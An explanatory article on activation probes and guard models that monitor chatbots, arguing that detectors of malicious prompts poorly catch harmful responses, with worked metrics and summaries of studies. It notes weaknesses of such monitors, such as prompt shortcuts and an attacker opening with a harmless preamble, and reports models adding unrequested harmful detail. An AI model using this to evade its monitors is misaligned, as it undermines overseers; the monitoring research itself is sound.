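# Detecting harmful responses and malicious prompts with activation probes

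## Prompts, responses and probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores some property of the text, such as whether it is harmful. Developers use probes to monitor chatbots because they need little compute, and they train most safety probes to recognise malicious requests. But the harm comes from the model's response, and a model can refuse a malicious request or give a harmful answer to an innocent one. The question is whether a probe that catches malicious prompts also catches harmful responses, especially when the prompt was innocent.

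A prompt can be harmful or benign, and the response can be harmful or safe, which gives four combinations. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of someone asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. If the model refuses and offers help with the user's own network, the prompt is harmful but the response is safe. If it lists the steps for breaking in, both are harmful. When a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old with a fever, the prompt is benign, and a response that gives the dose for the child's weight is safe. Giving the adult dose would be a harmful response to a benign prompt, or benign-prompt harm for short. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompt-response pairs into the same four groups.

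Prompt harm is thus a property of the request, fixed before any model answers, while response harm is a property of the answer a particular model wrote. What counts as harmful depends on the labelling question, and the usual wordings fit the parent's case badly. Mishra and colleagues count a response as harmful if it complies with a malicious intent. The parent had no such intent, so a strict reader could label the overdose safe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, marks an exchange (a prompt together with its response) as positive if it contains harmful content that requires refusal, but the model should give the parent the correct dose rather than refuse.

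### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on both the prompt and the response so far.

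A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so, before it outputs probabilities. It first turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and position, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. An activation, written h, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In the original transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, h had 512 numbers, and in large models it now has several thousand. An 80-layer model computes 24,000 activations for a 300-token answer.

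Information passes from one token to another only through attention, the step at which a layer mixes a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. In models that write from left to right, the layer computes a raw score for every pair of tokens and then, as Jurafsky and Martin describe, sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the next step turns into a weight of zero. Each activation therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The activation on the word "fever" in the parent's question is the same whichever dose the model goes on to give. An activation on the tenth word of the answer, however, can carry information about the whole prompt and the nine answer words before it, so a probe that reads only answer tokens can still use information about the prompt.

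### The probe and its training

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard definition of the method: take a model that is already trained, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from its internal vectors. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number called the bias. The dot product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. Adding the bias gives the logit, z = w·h + b, which can take any value. The sigmoid maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability of harm. For a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.4, −1) and bias b = −0.2, the logit is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, and p is about 0.62.

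To train the probe, a developer collects texts with labels y, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs them through the frozen language model and stores the activations at a chosen layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking on the rest in rotation. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A harmful example that scores 0.01 adds 4.6, while one that scores 0.9 adds 0.1. In the basic version, each step moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, so a harmful example with too low a score moves w towards its own activation.

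A probe trained to match the labels can learn a different property from the one they are meant to mark. If every harmful answer in the training set follows a malicious prompt and every safe answer follows a benign one, a probe that detects malicious prompts fits the labels as well as one that detects harmful answers, and the loss does not favor the second. Belinkov also cautions that a probe that predicts a property well shows that the activations carry information correlated with it, but does not show whether the model uses that information.

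### From scores to an alarm

A linear probe scores each token separately, but classifying a whole answer requires a single score. For example, an eight-token answer with harmful content between a harmless opening and ending might have logits of −2, −2, −1, 3, 4, 3, −2, −3. Common ways of combining these logits give widely different scores for the answer.

| Rule | How it works | Combined logit |
|---|---|---|
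| Mean | average over all tokens | 0.0 |
| Maximum | highest single token | 4.0 |
| Last token | final token only | −3.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | average every run of three neighbouring tokens, keep the highest | 3.3 |
| Exponential moving average | at each token, half the new score plus half the running average (starting from 0); keep the highest | 2.7 |

The mean dilutes a short harmful passage, more so in longer texts. With the maximum, one stray token can set off the probe. Both moving averages are a compromise, since they give a high score only if several tokens in a row score high. The exponential version requires storing only one number between tokens, which makes it convenient for scoring a response as it streams. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains its probe with a sliding-window mean and switches to the exponential average in use for a similar reason. McKenzie and colleagues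 also test attention probes, which use a second learned vector to weight each token.

If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses, cuts the answer off or sends the exchange for closer review. The textbook default is p = 0.5, but developers can choose any threshold. A lower one catches more harmful text but also flags more innocent text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on a separate validation set, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. A threshold that works well on one collection of texts may work badly on another, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends that anyone who deploys a probe recalibrate it on their own data.

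### Where the probe reads

The read position is the token, or range of tokens, at which a probe takes its activations. An input-side probe takes them from the prompt, before the model generates any answer tokens. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), for example, takes activations immediately before the model starts to write and treats the probe's output as the probability that the input will draw a harmful response. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also monitor only the inputs to Gemini models, looking for requests to help with cyberattacks.

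An output-side probe uses activations from the response tokens. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the model writes up to 64 tokens in response to a toxic prompt, and the probe receives the average activation over only those tokens. A separate toxicity classifier labels the response. Some probes cover both the prompt and the response. Those in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) receive both in full, and a positive score means the response is unsafe.

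Developers choose which tokens a probe reads separately from which labels they train it on. They can use response labels to train a probe that reads the prompt, or run a probe trained on prompt labels over the response. All of these are called "harmfulness probes", so any reported score should come with a description of the tokens read and the labels used.

### Guard models

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that reads a prompt or response and classifies its safety. A widely used example is Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters (the trained numbers inside a network). *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares its method with four such guards and notes that they use only the raw text, not the activations of the model being monitored. Like probes, guards can be applied at different points. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model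 Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) distinguishes pre-model guards, which classify the prompt before the main model sees it, from post-model guards, which classify the prompt and the finished response together.

A linear probe needs far less computation than a guard model. A language model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it reads, so a guard with eight billion parameters does about eight billion. A linear probe on an activation of 8,192 numbers, the size in Llama-3.3-70B, does 8,192, about a million times fewer. Obtaining the activations takes no extra computation, because the main model already computes them to answer. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

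A guard has some advantages over a probe. It works on text from any source, including models whose internals are inaccessible, and it uses a whole language model's knowledge to judge that text. The two also work well together, because a probe can screen everything and pass only the uncertain cases to a guard.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector of response harm runs on 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 contain a harmful response.

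| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which lies closer to the lower of the two and is 0.71 here. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right, here 93.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, where 100 posts in a million are on the topic of interest, a useless classifier that never flags a post is 99.99% accurate.

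Unlike these figures, which all change with the threshold, AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even if the detector misses most harmful cases when false alarms are kept low enough for a real service. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

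Precision has a further dependence, on how common harm is. Write q for the share of exchanges that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = q·r / (q·r + (1 − q)·f)

The same detector, with r = 80% and f = 5%, has very different precision depending on how much of the traffic is harmful. Its precision is 94% on a test set that is half harmful, 64% when one exchange in ten is harmful (as in the table), and 1.6% when one in a thousand is. At one in a thousand, it raises about 62 false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches, because 5% of the harmless exchanges is far more than 80% of the harmful ones. Reaching even 50% precision at that rate would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%.

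Recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC do not change with this shift, so Mishra and colleagues put more weight on F1 and on AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. The chance level of AUPRC is the share of harmful cases in the data, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is poor on a balanced test set but very good when one case in a thousand is harmful.

Even a suitable metric can hide harmful answers to benign prompts if it pools all the cases. Suppose a test set has 1,000 exchanges. Of the 200 harmful prompts, 95 got harmful answers and 105 got refusals. Of the 800 benign prompts, 5 got harmful answers. A detector that ignores the answers and flags all 200 harmful prompts, and nothing else, has 95% recall and an AUROC of 0.92 for response harm, yet it misses every harmful answer to a benign prompt. A four-cell test shows this failure by reporting each combination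 of prompt and answer separately. The detector catches 95 of 95 harmful answers after harmful prompts and 0 of 5 after benign ones, with false alarms on all 105 refusals and none of the 795 ordinary answers.

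## What can be known before the answer is written

Suppose the parent asks for the paracetamol dose twice, in exactly the same words, and the model first gives the right dose for a two-year-old, then the adult dose. The activations on the question are the same both times, so an input-side probe gives both exchanges the same score. It either flags both, which raises one false alarm, or flags neither and misses the overdose. More training data or a larger probe would not help, because the exchanges differ only in the answer, which the model writes after the probe has scored the question.

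### One score for every possible answer

The argument rests on causal attention, the masking of later tokens. Write x for the prompt, H(x) for the activations on it, and r for the response that the model happens to sample. Let y be 1 if that response is harmful and 0 if it is safe. An input-side probe computes some function of H(x), and r does not appear in it. The most it can estimate is

η(x) = P(y = 1 | x, model)

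which is the probability that this model, with its current sampling settings, answers x harmfully. The cross-entropy loss leads to the same quantity. If a probe gives the score s to a prompt with tendency η, its expected loss is −η log s − (1 − η) log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = η. For η = 0.1 the smallest value is about 0.33, and no probe on the prompt can get below it, since one answer in ten is harmful and all ten get the same score.

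Reading activations instead of text does not raise this ceiling. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The activations therefore hold the same information as the prompt, and neither contains the random draws that will be made in sampling the answer. A guard model that reads only the prompt has the same ceiling. Activations may still make η easier to estimate, because they come from the model that is about to answer.

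Random sampling can change whether a model refuses a harmful prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). Depending on the model, the response to 18–28% of the prompts varied between refusal, partial answer and full answer. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Seeds and temperatures affect only the sampling, so an input-side probe would have given all 20 runs the same score.

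At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token. In principle the prompt then determines the answer, so η is either 0 or 1 and a perfect input-side probe is possible. But the probe would have to predict from the prompt's activations what the model will compute over hundreds of further tokens. Real systems are also not perfectly repeatable at temperature 0. In Larsen's runs, 5–12% of prompts still changed category, which Larsen attributes to floating-point differences on the processors and noise in the labels.

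### Three targets

A developer who trains a "harm" probe could be aiming at any of three things.

| Target | What it depends on | How to label it | The parent's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | the request | read the request | benign |
| Harmful tendency, η | the request, the model and its sampling settings | sample many answers and count the harmful ones | perhaps 0.3% |
| Response harm | the answer the model wrote | read that answer | harmful if it gives the adult dose |

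*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk.

Two equally harmful requests can differ greatly in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the target model. They estimated that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The most effective of 25 rewordings, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, raised that probability to 28%. A careful annotator would give both versions the same prompt label.

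A single answer is also weak evidence of a model's tendency to answer a question harmfully. When Angell and colleagues took one answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful questions at temperature 0, only 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question at temperature 1, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, another open model, the figure was 18%, so the tendency depends on the model as well as the question.

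This means that labeling the tendency takes many samples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) draws eight answers per prompt and counts the prompt as answered if the model complies at least once. That works for prompts the model answers often, but if the tendency is 1%, there is only an 8% chance that any of the eight answers is harmful. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they draw from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

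The targets are easy to confuse. *Learning to Stay Safe* treats its probe's output as a tendency, but also describes the probe as capturing harmful intent, which is a property of the request. A prompt-side score can also mix the harmfulness of the request with whether the model is set to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) test this distinction experimentally in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*.

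### A perfect detector of malicious prompts

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of target can matter. A service receives 10,000 benign prompts and 100 malicious ones, and the model gives harmful answers to 30 of the benign prompts (0.3%) and 10 of the malicious ones (10%). Each benign prompt is much less likely to get a harmful answer, but there are so many of them that they account for three quarters of the harmful answers.

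In this example, a perfect input-side probe for malicious prompts flags 100 prompts, 10 of which lead to harmful answers. Its precision for response harm is 10%, and its recall is 25% because it finds 10 of the 40 harmful answers. Its AUROC is 1 for prompt harm but only 0.62 for response harm. A real detector could do worse if the malicious prompts it detects most easily are the ones the model refuses anyway.

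The precision of any input-side probe is, on average, the mean tendency of the prompts it flags. A probe trained to estimate η could therefore beat the perfect detector of malicious prompts, but only if the tendency varies among benign prompts. If every benign prompt has the same 0.3% chance of a harmful answer, the probe cannot pick out the 30 that led to one, and it can catch them all only by flagging all 10,000. Suppose instead that 20 of the 30 come from 100 questions about children's medicines, each with a 20% chance of a harmful answer. A probe that flags those questions along with the malicious prompts raises 200 flags and catches 30 of the 40 harmful answers, with a precision of 15%.

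Some unevenness of this kind is likely. To study sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, Angell and colleagues had to choose innocent but leading questions, because a typical safe prompt almost never produces either. Even so, the improved probe in the example raises 170 false alarms, and avoiding them requires reading the answers.

### The prompt shortcut

Moving the probe to the answer removes the ceiling, but the probe may still rely on the prompt, because the activations there also carry information about the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the activation at the last token of an exchange almost surely identifies the whole text, including the prompt. A linear probe cannot extract all of that information, but whether the request was malicious may well be among the easier things to extract.

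In another invented test set of 1,000 exchanges, 450 have a harmful prompt and a harmful response, 450 have a benign prompt and a safe response, 50 have a benign prompt and a harmful response, and 50 have a harmful prompt and a safe response. An output-side probe that has learned to detect only the harmfulness of the prompt flags the 500 exchanges with harmful prompts, and so classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. Its accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC for response harm are all 90%, but it misses all 50 harmful responses to benign prompts.

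Training can produce a probe that flags exactly the harmful prompts even when the activations carry a useful signal about the answer. Suppose the probe can tell without error whether the prompt was harmful, and can tell whether the answer is harmful with 80% accuracy, regardless of the prompt. If the training set has the same mix as the test set, the prompt signal matches the response label 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the probe adds or subtracts log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the prompt and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the answer. A benign prompt with a harmful-looking answer gets a logit of −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81, or a probability of 0.31, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. A harmful prompt with a harmless-looking answer, such as a refusal, gets 0.69 and is flagged. The prompt therefore determines which side of the threshold the score falls on, even though the answer has substantial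 weight.

If the training set had 250 exchanges of each kind instead, the prompt would match the label only half the time. The best weight for the prompt would be log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the probe would rely on the answer alone.

Real datasets contain this shortcut. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tried to predict the safety labels of responses from embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text. Two of the four embedding models were language models, and their embeddings were averages of final-layer activations. Simple classifiers given only the prompt still reached an AUROC of 0.68–0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74–0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of responses that people labelled for safety. Because no test prompt appeared in the training data, the classifiers had learned which kinds of prompt tend to draw unsafe responses rather than memorised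 individual prompts.

Kadadekar then restricted PKU-SafeRLHF to pairs of one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. The prompt-only AUROC fell to exactly 0.500, because both members of a pair get the same score. Linear classifiers that received only the response reached 0.73–0.84 on these pairs, so the responses did contain a signal. For BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, the prompt-only scores fell to 0.52–0.55 and the response-only scores were 0.63–0.70.

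### The four-cell test

A second probe that reads only the answer and makes mistakes at random in 10% of cases would have the same accuracy as the 90% probe on the same 1,000 exchanges. An evaluation therefore has to report the results of a four-cell test, which distinguishes the two probes.

| Prompt / response | Exchanges | Flagged by the prompt-reading probe | Flagged by the answer-reading probe |
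|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful / harmful | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Benign / harmful | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Harmful / safe | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Benign / safe | 450 | 0 | 45 |

A detector of response harm should flag most harmful responses and few safe ones, whether the prompt is harmful or benign. A detector of prompt harm also does well when a harmful prompt gets a harmful response or a benign prompt gets a safe one, so these cases can't show whether a detector relies on the response. The evidence has to come from harmful prompts with safe responses and benign prompts with harmful responses, which together make up only a tenth of this test set and could be far rarer in real traffic.

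Each of those cells therefore needs enough cases. If a probe catches 45 of 50 harmful answers to benign prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 78% to 97%. At the 0.3% rate in the earlier example, a tester would have to sample answers to nearly 17,000 benign prompts to find 50 such cases, so test sets may have to include constructed ones. If the constructed answers differ in style from what the model normally writes, the probe can use that difference as another shortcut.

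A probe might do well in the benign/harmful cell just by recognising risky topics, such as children's medicines, and flagging those exchanges whatever the answer was. To test for this, the tester can use pairs like Kadadekar's, with a harmful and a safe answer to the same benign prompt, and check whether the harmful one scores higher. A probe that relies on the prompt alone cannot do better than chance on these pairs.

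### What the argument leaves open

Input-side probes can still be useful as forecasts despite the ceiling. Mishra and colleagues trained five text classifiers on prompts with their responses, then withheld the responses at test time. Four of the five reached an AUPRC of 0.38–0.51 for response harm without the response, where chance was 0.036, and 0.65–0.71 with it. The fifth, Llama Guard, scored 0.05 without the response and 0.89 with it. Classifiers trained on prompts alone might have forecast better, but the study did not include any.

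Forecasts can also use the model's activations. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) used the prompt activations of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict its average activations on the answer. They sampled four answers per prompt and trained on 500,000 prompts. A linear map from the last prompt token explained 78% of the variance between prompts in the mean over the four answers, and a neural network that used the whole prompt explained 88%. They could also predict fairly well which prompts had the most varied answers. When they used these forecasts to predict unwanted behaviour, however, all four answers to a prompt got the same probability, while a probe on the actual answers scored each one separately.

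A forecast is valuable when a decision can't wait for the answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which studies probes for hallucination, gives the examples of a service that would rather block medical or legal advice before the first word and a system that could look up a source before it starts to write. A forecast can also be used to choose which exchanges get closer monitoring. The strict ceiling no longer applies once the model has written even one token, and *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts its forecasts from that point.

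The argument also doesn't show that an output-side probe will work. Such a probe can avoid the prompt shortcut and still learn another one from the response. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models from six families treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, although a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content. In the parent's case, the probe may fail for a different reason. Activations on the answer encode the dose and the child's age, but if the model has not inferred that the dose is too high for that age, they may contain nothing that a linear probe can use to identify the answer as dangerous.

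## How often prompt harm and response harm differ

Two studies from 2026 labeled prompts and responses separately, on very different material. In both, the prompt label was a poor guide to whether the response was harmful, so a detector of malicious prompts would have been a poor substitute for a detector of harmful responses.

### From prompt severity to response severity

In the smaller study, from Microsoft, trained annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts to fit four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high). They wrote 396 safe prompts and 854 harmful ones, including 344 of high severity. The researchers sent 961 of the prompts to GPT-5.1 and 289 to GPT-4, without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and with the content filters off. Human annotators then independently rated the responses on the same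 scale.

The response was less severe than the prompt in 763 exchanges (61%), equally severe in 447 (36%) and more severe in 40 (3.2%, 95% confidence interval 2.4–4.3%). In 364 of the 447 equally severe exchanges, both the prompt and the response were safe, so 83 responses matched the severity of a harmful prompt. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 745 got a completely safe response.

The published counts are enough to fill in all four combinations.

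| | Harmful response | Safe response | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 | 12.8% |
| Safe prompt | 32 | 364 | 8.1% |

A harmful prompt was only about one and a half times as likely as a safe one to get a harmful response. The prompt and response labels agreed on 38% of the exchanges.

The researchers considered a policy of reviewing responses only when the prompt is harmful. Of the 854 responses reviewed, 109 are harmful, a precision of 0.128. The policy catches 109 of the 141 harmful responses, a recall of 0.773, and misses the 32 that follow safe prompts. A perfect input-side probe for prompt harm would make the same selections, so it would also flag 745 of the 1,109 safe responses, a false-alarm rate of 67%. Its AUROC for response harm would be 0.55, barely above chance.

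Those 32 responses also make up most of the 40 escalations, where the response was more severe than the prompt. The researchers describe two ways this happened. In the first, the model added harmful detail that nobody asked for. For example, one prompt said only that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model agreed, then described how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and the annotators rated the response medium for violence. In the second, the model did what the user wanted but went further than the prompt. For example, a user described an interest in bondage and listed some equipment, and GPT-5.1 gave practical instructions for each item, which raised the sexual rating from medium to high.

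Neither response would obviously endanger anyone. The first is history, and much of the second is safety precautions. The scale mostly measures how explicit and detailed the text is, and nearly all of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts were of low severity. None of the four categories covers mistaken medical advice, so a response that recommended the adult paracetamol dose for a two-year-old would probably be rated safe. The study shows that ordinary models sometimes give harmful responses to benign prompts, but the cases it found are mostly mild and fall within those four categories.

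How often harm carried over from prompt to response also depended on the topic. Responses to sexual prompts contained harmful sexual content 25% of the time, usually because the model complied at the same level of severity. For hate, violence and self-harm, the figures were 7–11%. The choice of model mattered less. After adjustment for prompt severity, 11.8% of GPT-4's responses and 11.2% of GPT-5.1's were harmful, a difference well within the margin of error.

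The researchers then repeated the exercise with 600 public prompts and six models, using GPT-5 to assign the labels. Most of the prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse questions that only look unsafe. The response was more severe than the prompt in 5.9% of the 3,600 exchanges. Depending on the model, 6–14% of safe prompts and 7–27% of harmful prompts got a harmful response. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, the rate was slightly higher after safe prompts (8.6%) than after harmful ones (7.4%). These figures are less reliable than the human-labelled ones because GPT-5 rated some accurate historical answers as violent.

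### Why model graders did worse on responses

To test how reliable such labels are, the Microsoft researchers compared GPT-5 with the human annotators on the original 1,250 exchanges. A grader makes four decisions per text, one for each category, which gives 5,000 decisions each for prompts and responses. The published results imply that GPT-5 found about 92% of the harm that people had marked in prompts, with a precision of about 0.82. In responses it found 48%, with a precision of 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, also did better on prompts, finding about 86% of the harm there and a third of the harm in responses. The graders still did worse on responses when their instructions included worked examples, even when the examples came from responses.

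Part of the gap comes from how rare harmful responses are. People marked harm in 17% of prompt decisions but only 2.9% of response decisions, and precision falls when positive cases are rarer, as the first section explained. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector that had an average precision of 0.955 on two collections in which most or all cases were positive. On a third, in which about one case in ten was positive, its precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted by the first section's formula.

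*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes correcting for this by recomputing precision and F1 as if every test set had the same share of positive cases. The formula stays the same, but the common share replaces the actual one. The table applies this correction to GPT-5's grades, using each of the two shares.

| GPT-5 grading | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 if 17% is harmful | F1 if 2.9% is harmful |
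|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.92 | 4.1% | 0.87 (actual) | 0.56 |
| Responses | 0.48 | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.31 (actual) |

GPT-5's F1 score is 0.87 on prompts and 0.31 on responses. If harm were as rare in prompts as it is in responses, its score on prompts would fall to 0.56, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate. Rarity therefore explains about half of the gap. The false-alarm rates on prompts and responses are nearly equal, so most of the other half comes from GPT-5's much lower recall on responses, which rarity does not affect.

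One likely reason for the lower recall is that the harm in responses was milder. Of the 146 harmful response labels, 68% were of low severity, compared with 28% of the harmful prompt labels. Another likely reason is the way responses present harmful material. The researchers had two language models sort GPT-5's 329 errors on responses into seven patterns. The two models agreed on 81% of the errors and a third model settled the rest, so the counts are approximate. In 63 of the 76 misses, the harmful material had an educational, medical, historical, fictional or similar framing. In 143 of the 233 false alarms, the response was safe but contained words associated with harm, such as the language of a refusal or of crisis support. Responses were typically about ten times as long as prompts, but the models attributed no errors mainly to a harmful passage being lost in a long safe response.

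These errors matter for probes because developers often use a language model to label the training data. If they trained an output-side probe on GPT-5's labels for these responses, 77% of the examples labeled harmful would actually be safe, and many of those would mention something dangerous. The probe could then learn to detect dangerous topics instead of harmful responses.

Graders don't always do worse on responses than on prompts after accounting for how much rarer harmful responses are. For *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues had three people label each exchange in a test set for prompt harm and response harm. In the final labels, 46% of the prompts and 17% of the responses were harmful. Their guard model, also called WildGuard, had an F1 of 0.889 on prompts and 0.754 on responses. The published scores don't separate precision from recall, but if both were 0.889 on prompts, the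 lower rate of harm in responses would by itself reduce F1 to 0.755. If precision and recall differed by a plausible amount, the predicted F1 would be between 0.71 and 0.80. A newer eight-billion-parameter guard, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team, also scored 0.889 on prompts and reached 0.789 on responses in its stricter mode. The rarity of harmful responses could therefore explain the whole gap between prompt and response scores on this test set.

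Special training doesn't seem to explain the contrast with the Microsoft results, because GPT-4, working only from written instructions, scored 0.879 on Rao and colleagues' prompts and 0.773 on the responses. More likely, their responses were easier to judge. Rao and colleagues generated most of them by telling models either to comply or to refuse, which should produce fewer borderline cases like the mildly explicit answers in the Microsoft sample.

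### The same prompts sent to seven models

In the larger study, Mishra and colleagues used 5,992 prompts from public datasets, each already labeled malicious or benign. They sent each prompt to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which gave 41,944 exchanges. A language model judged whether each response was harmful, and people checked 1,050 of the exchanges.

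The prompt and response labels agree on 50.46% of the exchanges. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.06, or about 0.03 using the Microsoft counts. Safe responses to malicious prompts account for more than 20,700 of the roughly 20,800 disagreements. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. The study's counts imply only about 35–60 harmful responses to benign prompts.

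The 50% figure may understate how useful prompt labels are for plainly dangerous requests, because most of the prompts labelled malicious are prompt injections, texts that try to make a model ignore its instructions. An injection can succeed without producing anything harmful, for instance if it gets the model to drop its assigned task. The prompt is still labelled malicious because it was an attempted attack, even though the response does no harm. Datasets also differ in how strictly they label prompts. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found more inconsistency in prompt labels than in response labels, and suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label them as unsafe.

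Models also differed in which prompts they answered harmfully. Of the 5,992 prompts, 509 (8.5%) got a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 of those (3.5%) got one from all seven. A prompt label is the same for every model, so it cannot capture these differences. However, the 3.5% figure exaggerates them. About 3.6% of the exchanges in the test set were harmful, and if that share holds for the whole collection, the 509 prompts got harmful responses from an average of about three models. Each model also answered each prompt only once. Larsen found that the same model often refuses a harmful prompt on one run and answers it on another, so some of the variation between models is probably chance.

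### How much of the response a classifier needs

Mishra and colleagues also tested their five text classifiers on partial responses. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.89 with all of it. The other four classifiers achieved most of their improvement over the prompt alone with the first 10% of the response.

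F1 also improved for the four classifiers other than Llama Guard, from 0.53–0.54 with the prompt alone to 0.65–0.70 with the full response. The best classifier in the study reached 0.81. Training on response labels made a large difference. Existing guards without this training had a precision of at most 0.50 on these labels, partly because their developers had defined harm differently.

Refusals may explain much of the early gain. Under the study's definition, only a response that complies can be harmful, and a model that refuses usually does so in its first sentence. A classifier that has read 10% of the response can therefore often tell whether the model is complying, which is a large part of judging whether the response is harmful. In the parent's case, however, the answer might open with the same reassuring sentences whether the dose that follows is right or wrong, so a classifier that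 stops reading before the dose cannot catch the mistake.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the same weakness by getting the model to start with a harmless preamble. They did not run a complete system that stops a response when the classifier flags it, so they give no figures for how many safe responses such a system would cut off or how much harmful text users would see before the cutoff.

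The same definition limits what the study can show about innocent prompts, since a strict judge would mark even a dangerous mistake as safe if the user meant no harm. The 35–60 harmful responses to benign prompts may include some where the prompt was mislabeled or the judge applied the definition loosely. Under this definition, the count would be low even if the models often gave innocent users bad advice.

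### Two samples and real traffic

The two studies differ most in how many of the harmful responses followed a benign prompt.

| | Microsoft study | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | written by annotators to fill a severity scale | public datasets, including many prompt injections |
| Harmful prompts | 68% | about 53% |
| Harmful responses | 11% | about 4% |
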